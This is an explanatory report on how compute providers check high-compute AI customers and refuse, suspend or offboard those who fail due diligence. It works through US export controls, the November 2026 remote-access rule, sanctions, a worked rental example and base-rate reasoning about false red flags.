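# Refusing, suspending and offboarding high-compute customers who fail due diligence

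## What it means for a high-compute customer to fail due diligence

Compute providers rent out computing power. The largest are general cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are newer firms whose main business is renting out the specialised chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. A high-compute customer rents enough of these chips to train or run advanced models at scale.

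Governments and researchers increasingly expect providers to check who their high-compute customers are, who owns them and what they intend to do with the chips. A customer fails due diligence when the provider cannot get a satisfactory answer to one of those questions, or gets one that counts against the customer. The provider then has to decide whether to serve the customer, and on what terms.

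### The market for rented AI chips

Advanced models run on clusters of thousands to tens of thousands of chips. Few AI developers can afford to build the data centres that house them, so most rent chips from a cloud provider. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes how the provider supplies the chips, power, cooling and network connections, and the customer uses them remotely. The provider bills by the chip-hour (one chip for one hour), so it always knows how many chips a customer is using and for how long, but it does not normally see the customer's code or data.

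Large customers rarely rent by the hour. According to CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*, its customers generally sign multi-year "take-or-pay" contracts for a fixed amount of capacity, so they owe payment whether or not they use the chips. The average contract, weighted by size, runs for about five years. CoreWeave also sells pay-as-you-go capacity.

A few buyers accounted for most of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft supplied 62% and one other customer a further 15%; the rest included Meta, IBM and the AI developers Cohere and Mistral. The concentration has since eased. At the end of 2025, no single customer made up more than 35% of CoreWeave's backlog (work under contract but not yet delivered), down from 85% a year earlier. The backlog has grown to about $132.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives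 $709 Million Loss* (2026).

A growing number of mid-sized companies also rent compute. On a February 2026 earnings call (transcript from MarketBeat, 2026), CoreWeave's chief executive named the coding company Cursor, the image and video generators Midjourney and Runway, and the online retailer Mercado Libre among its new customers for reserved capacity. He said the number of customers committed to spending at least $1 million had grown by nearly 150% in a year. Due diligence is likely to be hardest for this group, because providers already know who the largest customers, such as Microsoft, are.

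### Why providers check large customers

The idea of formal checks comes largely from *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023). Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are a banking practice in which the bank identifies a customer and its owners and verifies what they say. Microsoft had already called for something similar in AI, and Egan and Heim turned the suggestion into a scheme for the US government to adopt.

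Egan and Heim gave two reasons for it, a gap in export controls and public safety. The United States has restricted shipments of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but in 2023 a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet with no formal oversight. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, shares this concern and announced a rule on remote access in November (BIS, 2026). On public safety, Egan and Heim worried that the most powerful models might help people build biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and they saw large purchases of computing power as an early sign that someone was developing such a model.

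A provider that rents out compute can also restrict or shut off a customer's access at any time, whereas an exporter cannot recall a chip once it has shipped. Egan and Heim preferred targeted use of this power to a blanket ban on Chinese customers. They thought a ban would take business away from US providers and push China towards building its own capacity or renting elsewhere.

The scheme would work in steps:

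- The government sets a threshold, measured in the total number of calculations a customer buys. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the level of the models then leading the field, such as GPT-4, whose training cost an estimated $50 million.
- The provider converts chip-hours into calculations and watches the running total, with warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold.
- Before the customer crosses the threshold, the provider carries out enhanced due diligence: deeper checks on ownership, funding and intended use. It collects proof of incorporation, lists of directors and the identity of every beneficial owner, meaning any individual who, directly or through other companies, has substantial control of the customer or owns or controls at least 25% of it. It then compares the answers with government registers.
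- The provider reports customers that match a government list of high-risk features, goes on monitoring usage at a high level, and keeps records of the computing power it supplied or denied.

Egan and Heim write mostly about whom to check and what to ask, and say little about what should happen when a customer fails. The provider should end the access of any customer that reaches the threshold without completing the checks, and the regulator should be able to direct a provider to "pause or cease" service to anyone who breaks the rules. They do not examine in detail how a pause would affect a customer halfway through a project.

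The proposal has had some influence. In 2024 the Commerce Department put forward a rule for identifying foreign customers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes KYC checks on buyers of computing power in a much more ambitious plan to halt the largest training runs worldwide.

### Four roles for a compute provider

Heim and colleagues treat customer checks as part of a wider set of four roles that providers can play for regulators. As a securer, the provider protects its data centres and its customers' models from theft and attack. As a record keeper, it stores information about who used how much computing power, so that investigators can trace responsibility after an incident. As a verifier, it checks that customers are who they say they are and that their activities match their reports. As an enforcer, it restricts or withdraws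 computing power from a customer that breaks the rules.

Refusing, suspending and offboarding customers are all forms of enforcement. (Offboarding is the whole process of ending service, including giving notice, returning or holding data, deleting it and keeping records.) Heim and colleagues separate enforcement from verification. This makes sense because a provider may have to act on information that its own checks did not produce, such as police intelligence. It may also find a breach through its checks and respond without cutting the customer off.

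In 2024 Heim and colleagues judged it highly feasible to revoke a customer's account access, which providers already do routinely. They judged that a provider could not block one particular model while leaving the rest of the customer's work alone unless it could look at the customer's code or data. A provider worried about a single project will therefore often have to act on the whole account, or on the amount of capacity it supplies.

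### How these customers differ from a bank's

US banks have duties similar to those Egan and Heim proposed: they must identify customers and beneficial owners, examine risky ones more closely, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity. The comparison is useful, but it is inaccurate in three ways that matter once a customer has failed a check.

There are few high-compute customers. Egan and Heim expected their original threshold to catch only a handful of models, though they also expected the number to rise as training runs grew. Orders of that size usually go through a sales team, so the provider knows about them before any computing starts, and the customers are few enough to investigate individually. But a provider with a few dozen large customers probably has very little experience to draw on in judging which warning signs matter, whereas a large bank can learn from years of closed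 accounts.

High-compute customers also sign large, long contracts. A neocloud that drops its main customer may lose most of its revenue, whereas a bank that closes one company's account rarely loses a noticeable amount of business. The neocloud may also lose its lenders' confidence. CoreWeave, for example, finances much of its equipment with debt backed by its take-or-pay contracts. Such a provider has a strong commercial reason to accept a weak answer to a due diligence question.

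Finally, cutting off a customer's compute disrupts work in progress, whereas a bank that closes an account can normally return the balance. If the provider stops a training run, the customer is left with an unfinished model and keeps only the progress saved at the last checkpoint, a copy from which training can restart. If the customer is running a finished model for its own users, those users lose the service at once.

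### A worked example

An invented customer will serve to make the choices concrete. A young AI company asks a neocloud for 1,024 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, at $3 per chip-hour, to train a model. The arithmetic is:

- 1,024 chips × 24 hours × 90 days = 2,211,840 chip-hours, or about 2.2 million
- 2,211,840 chip-hours × $3 = $6,635,520, or about $6.6 million

Each day of service is worth about $74,000 to the provider.

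The price is realistic for late 2026. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the implied H100 rental price on 28 November at $2.95 per chip-hour. Six weeks earlier, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave $2.74 for completed neocloud rentals and a median of $3.53 for advertised rates. At rates between those two figures, the order would cost $6.1 million to $7.8 million.

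This is a modest order for this market. Egan and Heim had in mind purchases in the tens of millions of dollars, which the example would reach only with newer hardware. The same number of Nvidia B200 chips would cost about $21 million at the late-November price of $9.52. The order is still large enough to train a serious model, but the provider may never have heard of a customer buying at this scale.

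### Five ways to fail

The example company could fail the provider's checks in five ways. Some would be verification failures, where the provider cannot confirm a fact it needs. These do not show that the customer has done anything wrong. Others would be adverse findings, where the provider has evidence of a false statement, a forbidden owner or a forbidden use.

**The provider cannot confirm identity or ownership.** A holding company with its registered office in a country with no public register of owners owns 60% of the AI company. Its lawyer sends a letter naming two people as the beneficial owners but includes no supporting documents. The letter may be true. This is a verification failure, and the provider so far has no evidence against anyone.

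**The customer will not answer.** The provider asks who is paying the $6.6 million, and the company replies that its investor's name is confidential. This is a red flag, a fact suggesting that a customer is not who it says it is or will not do what it says. The refusal could still be innocent, because start-ups do sign confidentiality agreements with investors. Egan and Heim treat an unclear source of funding as a possible high-risk feature, and suggest that a customer might have to explain it or lose access.

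**An answer proves false.** For example, a company says that it grew out of a university laboratory and names the professor in charge, but the university replies that it has no such laboratory and has never employed the professor. This is a serious adverse finding. A director's out-of-date home address would also be a false answer, but few people would consider it as serious.

**The law bars the customer.** A company may name its owners honestly and provide documents showing that its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a US rule in force since 19 November 2026 can require a licence for the chips in a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to such companies. The provider may therefore be unable to serve the customer despite its honesty. A customer can also fall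 into this position during a contract, if a new owner buys it or the rules change.

**Usage contradicts the stated purpose.** Suppose the company said it wanted the chips to run a finished model for paying users. Demand of that kind usually rises and falls with the users' day. But the provider sees all 1,024 chips working at a steady full load and constantly exchanging data, which looks much more like training. This failure can appear only after service has begun. The provider also has to infer it from billing and network data, because it can't see the work itself. Heim and colleagues think providers can probably use such data to tell large-scale training from running finished models, but a customer may simply have changed its plans. The mismatch is a red flag until the provider learns more, and an adverse finding only if the evidence shows a false statement or a forbidden use.

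### The possible responses

A provider can take measures between full service and cutting the customer off. Heim and colleagues mention several, including slowing the customer's access and limiting the computing power for a suspicious workload while the provider investigates. The table lists the main responses from mildest to most severe. Continued service at a government's request comes last because it does not belong on that scale.

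| Response | What the provider does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again | Requests the missing facts and sets a deadline | The company has ten days to prove who owns its holding company |
| Capacity cap | Limits computing power until it has settled its doubts | The company starts with 128 chips and gets the other 896 later |
| Refusal | Declines the order before service begins | The company loses no work, but must look for chips elsewhere |
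| Suspension | Stops service reversibly and keeps the customer's data | Training stops on day 45, after about 1.1 million chip-hours, and the checkpoints stay in storage |
| Termination | Ends service permanently under the contract | The company must finish its model with another provider, if it can recover its data |
| Continued service at a government's request | Goes on serving a suspect so that an agency can watch it | Training carries on, and the company may never learn why |

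A provider may skip rows in the table. It can refuse a customer only before service starts and suspend one only afterwards, so the same doubt about ownership can have very different consequences depending on when it comes to light. If it emerges the day before the contract begins, the provider can turn the company away and lose a sale. By day 45, the company has used about $3.3 million of computing power and has a half-trained model on the provider's machines.

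The last row involves a keep-open request, in which a government agency asks a business to keep serving a suspect. The provider may already have ample grounds to terminate service, but doing so could warn the suspect and end the investigation.

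## When the law requires a provider to refuse or stop

Export controls and financial sanctions can require a provider to refuse a customer or stop serving it. Export controls restrict where certain goods go and who uses them, and financial sanctions forbid most business with named people and companies. Whether they apply depends on who the customer is, who owns it or what it does with the chips. Neither requires a provider to turn away every customer whose documents are incomplete.

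The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS enforces, still apply to a controlled chip after it leaves the United States, so a British company that rents out Nvidia chips has to follow them too. The remote-access rule of November 2026 is now part of the EAR and, like much of the EAR, depends on what a company knows.

### What counts as knowledge

Many licence requirements in the EAR apply only to a company that has "knowledge" of a forbidden user or use. Knowledge includes "an awareness of a high probability" as well as certainty, and the law firm Hughes Hubbard (2025) expects BIS to base future enforcement cases on that phrase. Officials can infer this awareness from evidence that a company disregarded facts it had or deliberately avoided finding out.

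Suppose the neocloud in the worked example receives its first payment from a bank account in Shenzhen, and the customer's engineers write from a Chinese company's email addresses. Even if nobody has told the neocloud that the customer has a Chinese parent, a sales manager who has seen both facts is probably aware of a high probability that it does. The neocloud could not use a blank space on the ownership form as a defense.

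BIS also forbids companies to "self-blind", that is, to avoid information so that they will not need a licence. The sales manager would be self-blinding if he told his staff not to ask who owned the holding company.

A verification failure, such as a missing document, amounts to knowledge only in combination with other facts. If a neocloud asked about a customer's owners, received an unsupported letter from a lawyer and has seen no other sign of trouble, it does not yet know anything about the owners. The general "Know Your Customer" guidance that accompanies the EAR does not expect a company to verify a customer's statements when there are no red flags.

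General Prohibition 10 bars a company from proceeding with a transaction when it knows that a violation has occurred, is about to occur or is intended. Hughes Hubbard point out that the ban covers using an item as well as buying or financing it. A provider could therefore have to switch off chips because a supplier shipped them illegally, even if the customer renting them has done nothing wrong.

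BIS has softened this for some data centres. In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country (one under a US arms embargo, such as China). They need the licence even if the chips are going somewhere else. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells (2026), the guidance does not, "until further notice", require data centres to stop using or servicing any chips they have already received without the necessary licence. BIS limited this assurance to genuine operators that otherwise comply with the EAR, and it is little help to a provider that wants to take on a new Chinese customer.

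### Red flags and what to do with them

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists 11 red flags. BIS wrote it mainly for companies that sell and ship chips, so several of the flags concern delivery addresses. The following are the most useful to a company that rents chips out:

- The provider cannot tell whether the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau, or the customer refuses to disclose this or gives incomplete information.
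- The customer resells computing power and does not or cannot affirm that its own users have their headquarters outside China.
- The customer has little or no presence online, or the English version of its website differs suspiciously from the version in another language.
- The customer shares an address with a party on a US restricted list, or has a similar one.
- The address of the reported end user belongs to a law office, a virtual office or a shipping company.
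- The customer received no advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls began, or received far more afterwards.

Some of these flags are more informative than others. Almost every young AI company would raise the last one. The customer in the worked example also raises the first, because nobody has proved who owns or controls the holding company.

Alongside the list, BIS recommends that a supplier check when the customer was incorporated, who owns it and whether the order fits its line of business, and obtain a signed statement of who will use the chips and for what. BIS also advises extra scrutiny of data centres with more than 10 megawatts of capacity for advanced chips, which is enough for several thousand H100s. A neocloud will therefore face these questions when it buys chips and again when it decides whom to serve.

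Under the general guidance, a company should also ask about any red flag and weigh the explanation. If it still has reason for concern, it should either refrain from the transaction or submit all the information to BIS, usually in a licence application. Ignoring the guidance is not in itself an offence, but a company that proceeds despite an unresolved red flag creates evidence from which BIS could later infer knowledge.

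All of this applies only to transactions that the EAR control. If a provider doubts a Norwegian customer's finances, and nothing connects the customer to a restricted party or use, the EAR do not govern the provider's response.

### Training for weapons or military intelligence

In a policy statement issued on the same day as the red flags, BIS (2025) said that AI training for companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau could require a licence. The requirement can arise when a company knows that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. It can apply however few chips the customer rents.

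It can apply to a supplier that exports chips to a data centre for such training, a data centre that switches chips it already has to such training, and a "US person" (broadly, an American individual or company) who supports the training in any way. The last case matters most to a US provider because it concerns the provider's own conduct and does not depend on a chip crossing a border.

A provider will rarely know enough for this restriction to apply, because it cannot see the customer's work. If it does learn of such a use, for example from a government agency or a careless email, it must stop unless it has a licence. BIS added that it might put a foreign company on its Entity List for training of this kind, even if the company had broken no rule. Suppliers need a licence to provide controlled goods to parties on that list.

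### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The gap that let Chinese companies rent chips they could not buy dates to a January 2009 advisory opinion from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, reports that BIS concluded in that opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations. BIS reaffirmed the opinion in 2014. Wiley Rein thinks the new rule narrows this position considerably but does not overturn it altogether.

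The rule, set out in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November as section 744.24 of the EAR. It is an interim final rule, so it is in force while BIS collects comments. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster.

BIS did not make the rental of computing power a licensable act. The licence attaches to the export, reexport or in-country transfer of the chips. An export takes a chip out of the United States, and a reexport takes it from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change in the chip's end user or end use within a foreign country, so it can happen without anyone moving the chip. The person who carries out one of these acts needs a licence if he knows at the time that the chips will go into a data centre that supplies a large amount of computing power to a D:5 customer. (A D:5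 customer here means a company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in a D:5 country or Macau.)

A provider can work through the rule as follows:

1. Check the hardware. The rule covers advanced AI chips such as the H100, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. Putting a US chip into a foreign-made server does not free it from the rule, however small a part of the server's value it represents.
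2. Find the customer's headquarters and those of its ultimate parent. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company is a D:5 customer. Access can be direct or indirect, so a provider that sells to a reseller has to ask who the reseller's customers are.
3. Add up the computing power. The rule applies above 12 million aggregate TPP, or total processing performance summed over all the chips.
4. Include linked data centres. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A provider cannot escape the threshold by dividing a customer's chips between two such sites.
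5. Ask whether the exemption for commercial recommender systems applies. These are the systems that online retailers and social media companies use to choose what to show people.
6. If the exemption does not apply, obtain a licence or keep the customer below the threshold. BIS reviews applications case by case.

The same rule also restricts where providers can build. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements.

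#### When the use changes later

The rule also covers a data centre that lawfully imports chips for European customers and takes on a Chinese customer a year later. If the new customer takes the data centre over the threshold, BIS treats the change as a new transfer, and the owner or operator must get a licence. Morrison Foerster notes that this requirement applies even to a company that had no part in the original export.

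The same reasoning probably applies when a Chinese company buys an existing customer. Suppose one buys the customer in the worked example on day 45, while the run is in a data centre outside the United States. Once the neocloud knows about the purchase, it needs a licence to let the run continue at full size. It could cut the customer from 1,024 chips to 757, just below the threshold, and apply for a licence to restore the rest.

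#### Data centres in the United States

The rule applies to data centres "wherever located", but the three acts that require a licence all involve a foreign country. A neocloud that buys and installs chips in Texas does not export, reexport or transfer them under the EAR, so the rule does not seem to stop it from renting them to a Chinese company. BIS's summary refers to "overseas data centers", which supports this reading. The restriction on supporting weapons and military-intelligence work would still apply, as would financial sanctions.

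This result is odd if the aim is to keep computing power from Chinese developers, but it follows from BIS's decision to regulate the movement of chips. A US provider should get legal advice before relying on this result, particularly if its US site is linked to a site abroad.

#### Recommender systems

BIS exempts commercial recommender systems because it does not think they pose the same threat to national security. The exemption may be hard to apply. A large Chinese social media company might use one cluster to rank videos during the day and train a language model at night, and the provider would see only how heavily the chips were used. A provider that relies on the exemption would be wise to get a written statement of use and compare it with its own usage data.

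### How many chips reach the threshold

TPP measures a chip's speed. To calculate it, take the largest number of operations the chip can perform in a second, in trillions, and multiply by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 gives 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second with "sparsity", a technique for skipping zeros. The export rules count the speed without sparsity, which is half as much:

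- 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP for one H100
- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96, so 758 chips exceed the threshold

It takes fewer of the newer B200 chips to reach the threshold. Nvidia's data sheet for a server with eight B200s lists 72,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second with sparsity, or 9,000 trillion per chip. Without sparsity, each chip performs 4,500 trillion, which gives it a TPP of 4,500 × 8 = 36,000.

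| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million | TPP of the example's 1,024 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 758 | 16.2 million |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 36.9 million |

The order in the worked example therefore exceeds the threshold with either chip. A capacity cap of 128 H100s would be only about 2 million TPP, so a provider still waiting for proof of ownership could begin service at that level without breaching this particular rule, whoever the owner turned out to be.

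The BIS threshold is much lower than the one Egan and Heim proposed, since renting 758 H100s for 90 days at $3 per chip-hour would cost only about $4.9 million. TPP is also a rate, while their threshold is a running total of calculations, so the BIS threshold appears to apply whether a customer rents 758 H100s for a day or a year.

It is less clear whether a provider has to add together the computing power it supplies to all its D:5 customers. BIS refers in its preamble to computing power for "an entity", which suggests a separate count for each customer. Morrison Foerster describes the threshold in terms of "companies" and suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves D:5 customers from the rest. The difference matters to a data centre with two unrelated Chinese customers that each rent 400 H100s, because each customer has 6.3 million TPP but the two together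 have 12.7 million. Until BIS clarifies the point, adding up the customers' totals is safer.

Some providers may have to refuse customers that the rule allows them to serve. Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* that chip sellers are refusing to supply neoclouds that rent any capacity to Chinese companies.

### Existing customers and the 90-day period

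Data centres that were already supplying more than the threshold amount to D:5 customers when BIS published the rule must obtain a licence within 90 days of 19 November 2026, by about 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Because this period applies to existing service, it probably would not cover a customer that had signed a contract but not yet received any chips.

A provider must have the licence by the deadline, so one that applies in February may well not get an answer in time. BIS has not set a specific penalty for missing the deadline, but in the same document it mentions Entity List designations and temporary export bans as measures it might take against foreign companies involved in evasion. Losing access to new chips could be worse than a fine for a neocloud that needs a steady supply of them.

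A provider should therefore decide early what it will do if the licence does not arrive. It could cut the customer's capacity below the threshold, move the customer's recommender work onto separate chips, or prepare to end the service. An AI company with a training run due to finish in March needs to know in December that its provider may have to stop the run.

There is also some doubt about how the law treats service that providers supplied before the rule. Morrison Foerster writes that BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments that gave D:5 customers remote access. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". Wiley Rein says US export controls did not previously bar data centres from providing this kind of access, and the 2009 opinion is good evidence for this.

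This disagreement matters when a provider applies for a licence, because it will have to describe the service it has been supplying. If BIS considers any of that service unlawful, the provider may be reporting its own violation. It should take legal advice before applying, but it should not miss the deadline waiting for the disagreement to be settled.

### Know-your-customer checks as a licence condition

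An export licence can also require a provider that receives chips under it to check its customers. In January 2026, BIS set out when it would consider licences to export certain advanced chips, roughly up to the level of Nvidia's H200, to China and Macau. Under the rule (Federal Register, 2026), the company that ultimately receives the chips must use "rigorous" KYC procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access.

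The applicant must also give BIS a list of remote users in eight places: Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The list must include users elsewhere whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of them. An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States.

This condition comes closer than any other US rule in force to requiring a provider to refuse a customer who fails verification. A data centre operator can hardly claim to keep out unauthorised parties if it admits customers without finding out who they are. But the condition binds only companies that receive chips under one of these licences. It does not apply to a neocloud in the US or Norway that bought its chips without needing one.

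### When a customer joins a restricted list

A customer can pass every check when it signs and appear on a government list a year later. The provider's legal obligations then depend on which list it is.

A provider needs a licence to supply a company on the Entity List with goods, software or technology covered by the EAR, so it could not ship the company a server or let it download controlled software without one. Being listed does not cancel the company's contracts or freeze its money. Remote computing is harder to classify. If the 2009 opinion still holds, computing power is not itself an item under the EAR, and renting it to a listed company outside the D:5 countries may not need a licence. However, a listed company with sole use of a cluster looks rather like the end user of the chips. A cautious provider would suspend service and ask BIS before relying on a 17-year-old opinion.

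Other governments may expect more than the US rules require. Malaysia, for example, has advised its data centres not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies on US blacklists, including Megaspeed (CNA, *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms*, 2026).

An Entity List entry does not currently cover the listed company's subsidiaries automatically. The Affiliates Rule, which BIS issued in September 2025, would change this. According to the law firm Parker Poe (2026), it would extend the licence requirement to any foreign company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by listed parties, and would require exporters to trace ownership as well as search the lists for a name.

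BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule in November 2025 during trade negotiations with China. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. If BIS does not extend it again, a customer's status could then change because of who owns it. In the worked example, the holding company owns 60% of the customer. If the holding company were on the Entity List, its listing would not cover the customer during the suspension, but once the rule applied, BIS would treat the customer, if foreign, as though it were listed itself. A provider signing a long contract this winter should find out now whether any company owns 50% or more of the customer.

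Under US financial sanctions, American companies may not provide services of any kind to people or companies on the Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals. The ban also covers any company in which listed parties together own 50% or more. It applies to existing contracts unless the Treasury issues a licence, which sometimes allows a short period to wind down business.

If the Treasury adds a US provider's customer to this list, the provider must therefore stop serving it at once. The provider cannot simply refund the balance, because the customer's money and its rights under the contract are property that the provider has to freeze. If the company in the worked example had paid its $6.6 million in advance and the Treasury listed it on day 45, the neocloud would have to hold about $3.3 million in a blocked account. Returning the checkpoints might also require a licence.

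The EU and the UK have their own sanctions lists. They too freeze the assets of listed parties and of companies those parties own or control, and forbid others to make funds or economic resources available to them. Computing power that a company can use to earn money may well count as an economic resource.

### Customers who merely fail verification

Suppose a customer is based in Texas or Norway, and the provider has found nothing against it but cannot confirm who owns its holding company. No general law in the United States, the EU or the UK appears to require the provider to refuse the customer for that reason alone.

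In the United States, BIS comes closest to such a duty in the November rule. BIS writes in the summary that data centres must perform "robust due diligence on their customers", including on ownership. But it describes this as part of complying with the new control, so the purpose is to find D:5 customers. The rule adds no duty for a data centre outside the control, such as one in Texas with chips bought in Texas. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal covered only foreign customers, and would have left providers to write their own procedures for those whose identity they could not verify.

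The EU's AI Act places duties on those who develop, supply and use AI systems and models, but it does not require a company that rents out chips to vet its customers. European and British export controls and sanctions, like American ones, apply to particular destinations, uses and listed parties. A provider that cannot identify a customer's owner risks serving a sanctioned party. This is a good reason to refuse, but the law leaves the provider to decide how much of that risk to accept.

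The table applies these rules to the worked example, assuming that the neocloud's data centre is outside the United States and that the customer wants all 1,024 chips.

| How the customer fails | Must the provider refuse or stop? |
|---|---|
| The provider cannot confirm who owns the holding company | Not for that reason alone. If the ultimate parent may be in a D:5 country, the provider should resolve the doubt, hold back or apply to BIS |
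| The company will not name its investor | Not for that reason alone. The investor's identity matters legally if it might control the company or be under sanctions |
| The university laboratory does not exist | No, unless the false story conceals a forbidden owner or use |
| The ultimate parent is in China | Yes, unless BIS grants a licence, the recommender exemption applies or the provider keeps the company below the threshold |
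| The company is training a model after saying it would only run one | No, unless the training is for a forbidden purpose. The 12 million threshold applies to both kinds of work |

The false statement about the university is probably the most troubling fact in the table, but the law does not require the provider to act on it. The law may, however, require the provider to stop serving the company with a Chinese parent, even though that company was honest.

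According to *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026), the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by a large majority in mid-January 2026. The bill would let BIS directly control foreign persons' remote access to US technology, even when no chip is exported or transferred. This could close the apparent gap for data centres in the United States. The bill would not require a provider to refuse an American customer whose ownership it could not confirm, and it would affect a Norwegian customer only if BIS used the new power to write a rule covering that customer.

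## Judging a red flag and choosing a response

Most red flags have innocent explanations, but a few do not, so a provider needs a consistent way to choose its response when the law leaves that choice open.

### From alert to decision

The steps below adapt what banks and exporters already do. They use the worked example, in which the customer's lawyer has named two owners but sent no documents.

1. Record the flag on the day it appears, with the fact in doubt and the name of whoever noticed it. "Owners of the holding company unconfirmed" is a useful entry, and "suspicious customer" is not.
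2. Freeze any expansion. The customer keeps the chips it has but gets no more until the provider decides. If the company has started on 128 chips, holding back the other 896 for ten days delays about $645,000 of revenue, or a tenth of the order.
3. Put specific questions to the customer, with a deadline. A request for the holding company's share register by 14 December is hard to misunderstand. A request for "more information about ownership" will probably produce another letter from the lawyer.
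4. Seek evidence that does not come from the customer. The provider can search company registers, telephone the university on a number it found for itself, and examine its own usage data. For data centres, BIS recommends site visits or independent certified auditors to confirm written statements, and a provider could ask the same of a customer that resells computing power. Small mismatches are also worth a look, such as a telephone number from the wrong country.
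5. Escalate to people outside sales, normally in compliance, security and legal.
6. Decide, and tell the customer as far as the law allows.
7. Write down the reasons, including the evidence in the customer's favour and what would change the decision.

Some banks keep poor records of why they refuse or close accounts. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British banks, found in *UK Payment Accounts Access and Closures* (2024) that some firms gave "other" as the reason for large proportions of these decisions. Some files were very brief, and several firms had to correct their stated reasons after checking cases by hand. A compute provider with records like these could not find out how often its red flags were false alarms. The FCA expects banks to have "reasonable and properly considered grounds" for refusing or closing an account. Its rules do not bind compute providers,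 but the standard would suit them.

### A default response for each kind of failure

When verification fails, the provider should first seek the missing fact or limit what the customer can do in the meantime. After an adverse finding, the provider must decide how serious it is.

| Failure | Default response | Evidence needed for a harsher response |
|---|---|---|
| The provider cannot confirm identity or ownership | Ask again, and cap capacity | A register contradicts the customer, or the deadline passes without documents or a good reason |
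| The customer will not answer | Hold the order, and offer to let an independent lawyer or auditor see the answer in confidence | The customer rejects the confidential route too, or other facts suggest that the investor controls it |
| An answer proves false | Freeze expansion and ask for an explanation | The falsehood was deliberate and concerned ownership, funding or use |
| The law bars the customer | Refuse, or reduce service to what the law allows | The customer hid the fact that makes service unlawful |
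| Usage contradicts the stated purpose | Ask what changed, and hold capacity at its present level | Logs, a victim's complaint or an agency's notice point to a forbidden use |

If the customer in the worked example misses its deadline, the neocloud can decline the rest of the order without concluding that anyone did wrong. It should then record the outcome as "could not verify" rather than "suspected of misuse", which would be untrue and could harm the customer if another provider or a government agency later saw it.

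### Why most flagged customers are honest

Suppose a large provider has 2,000 customers, 20 of whom intend serious misuse. A check catches 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags 5% of the honest customers. The figures are invented, but a check this accurate would be fairly good.

- Bad customers flagged: 20 × 90% = 18
- Honest customers flagged: 1,980 × 5% = 99
- Share of flagged customers who are bad: 18 ÷ 117 = 15%

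Most of the flagged customers are honest because the provider has far more honest customers than bad ones. If it automatically terminated service at every flag, it would cut off more than five honest customers for each bad one.

Now suppose staff review all 117 cases and keep 90% of the bad customers and 10% of the honest ones on the list.

- Bad customers remaining: 18 × 90% = 16.2
- Honest customers remaining: 99 × 10% = 9.9
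- Share of remaining customers who are bad: 16.2 ÷ 26.1 = 62%

The review removes about 89 honest customers and fewer than two bad ones from the list. It works this well only if the reviewers have new evidence. If they only reread the documents that raised the flag, they will tend to repeat the first check's mistakes, and the true share of bad customers among those still on the list will be nearer 15% than 62%.

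The result also depends on how rare bad customers are. If only two of the 2,000 customers were bad, instead of 20, fewer than 2% of those flagged by the first check would be bad, and the review would raise this share only to about 14%. A provider rarely knows which of these rates applies to its own customers.

Red flags also differ in how strongly they suggest that a customer is bad. The BIS flag for customers that had no advanced chips before October 2022 is weak. If 1% of customers were bad, and the flag applied to 95% of bad customers and 80% of honest ones, only 1.2% of flagged customers would be bad.

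A neocloud with 40 customers and the same rates should expect about two false alarms in all. It can investigate both thoroughly, so it has little excuse for terminating customers automatically.

### Evidence on false alarms

No public figures show how often compute providers wrongly suspect their large customers. The nearest evidence comes from banks, which have monitored transactions for decades.

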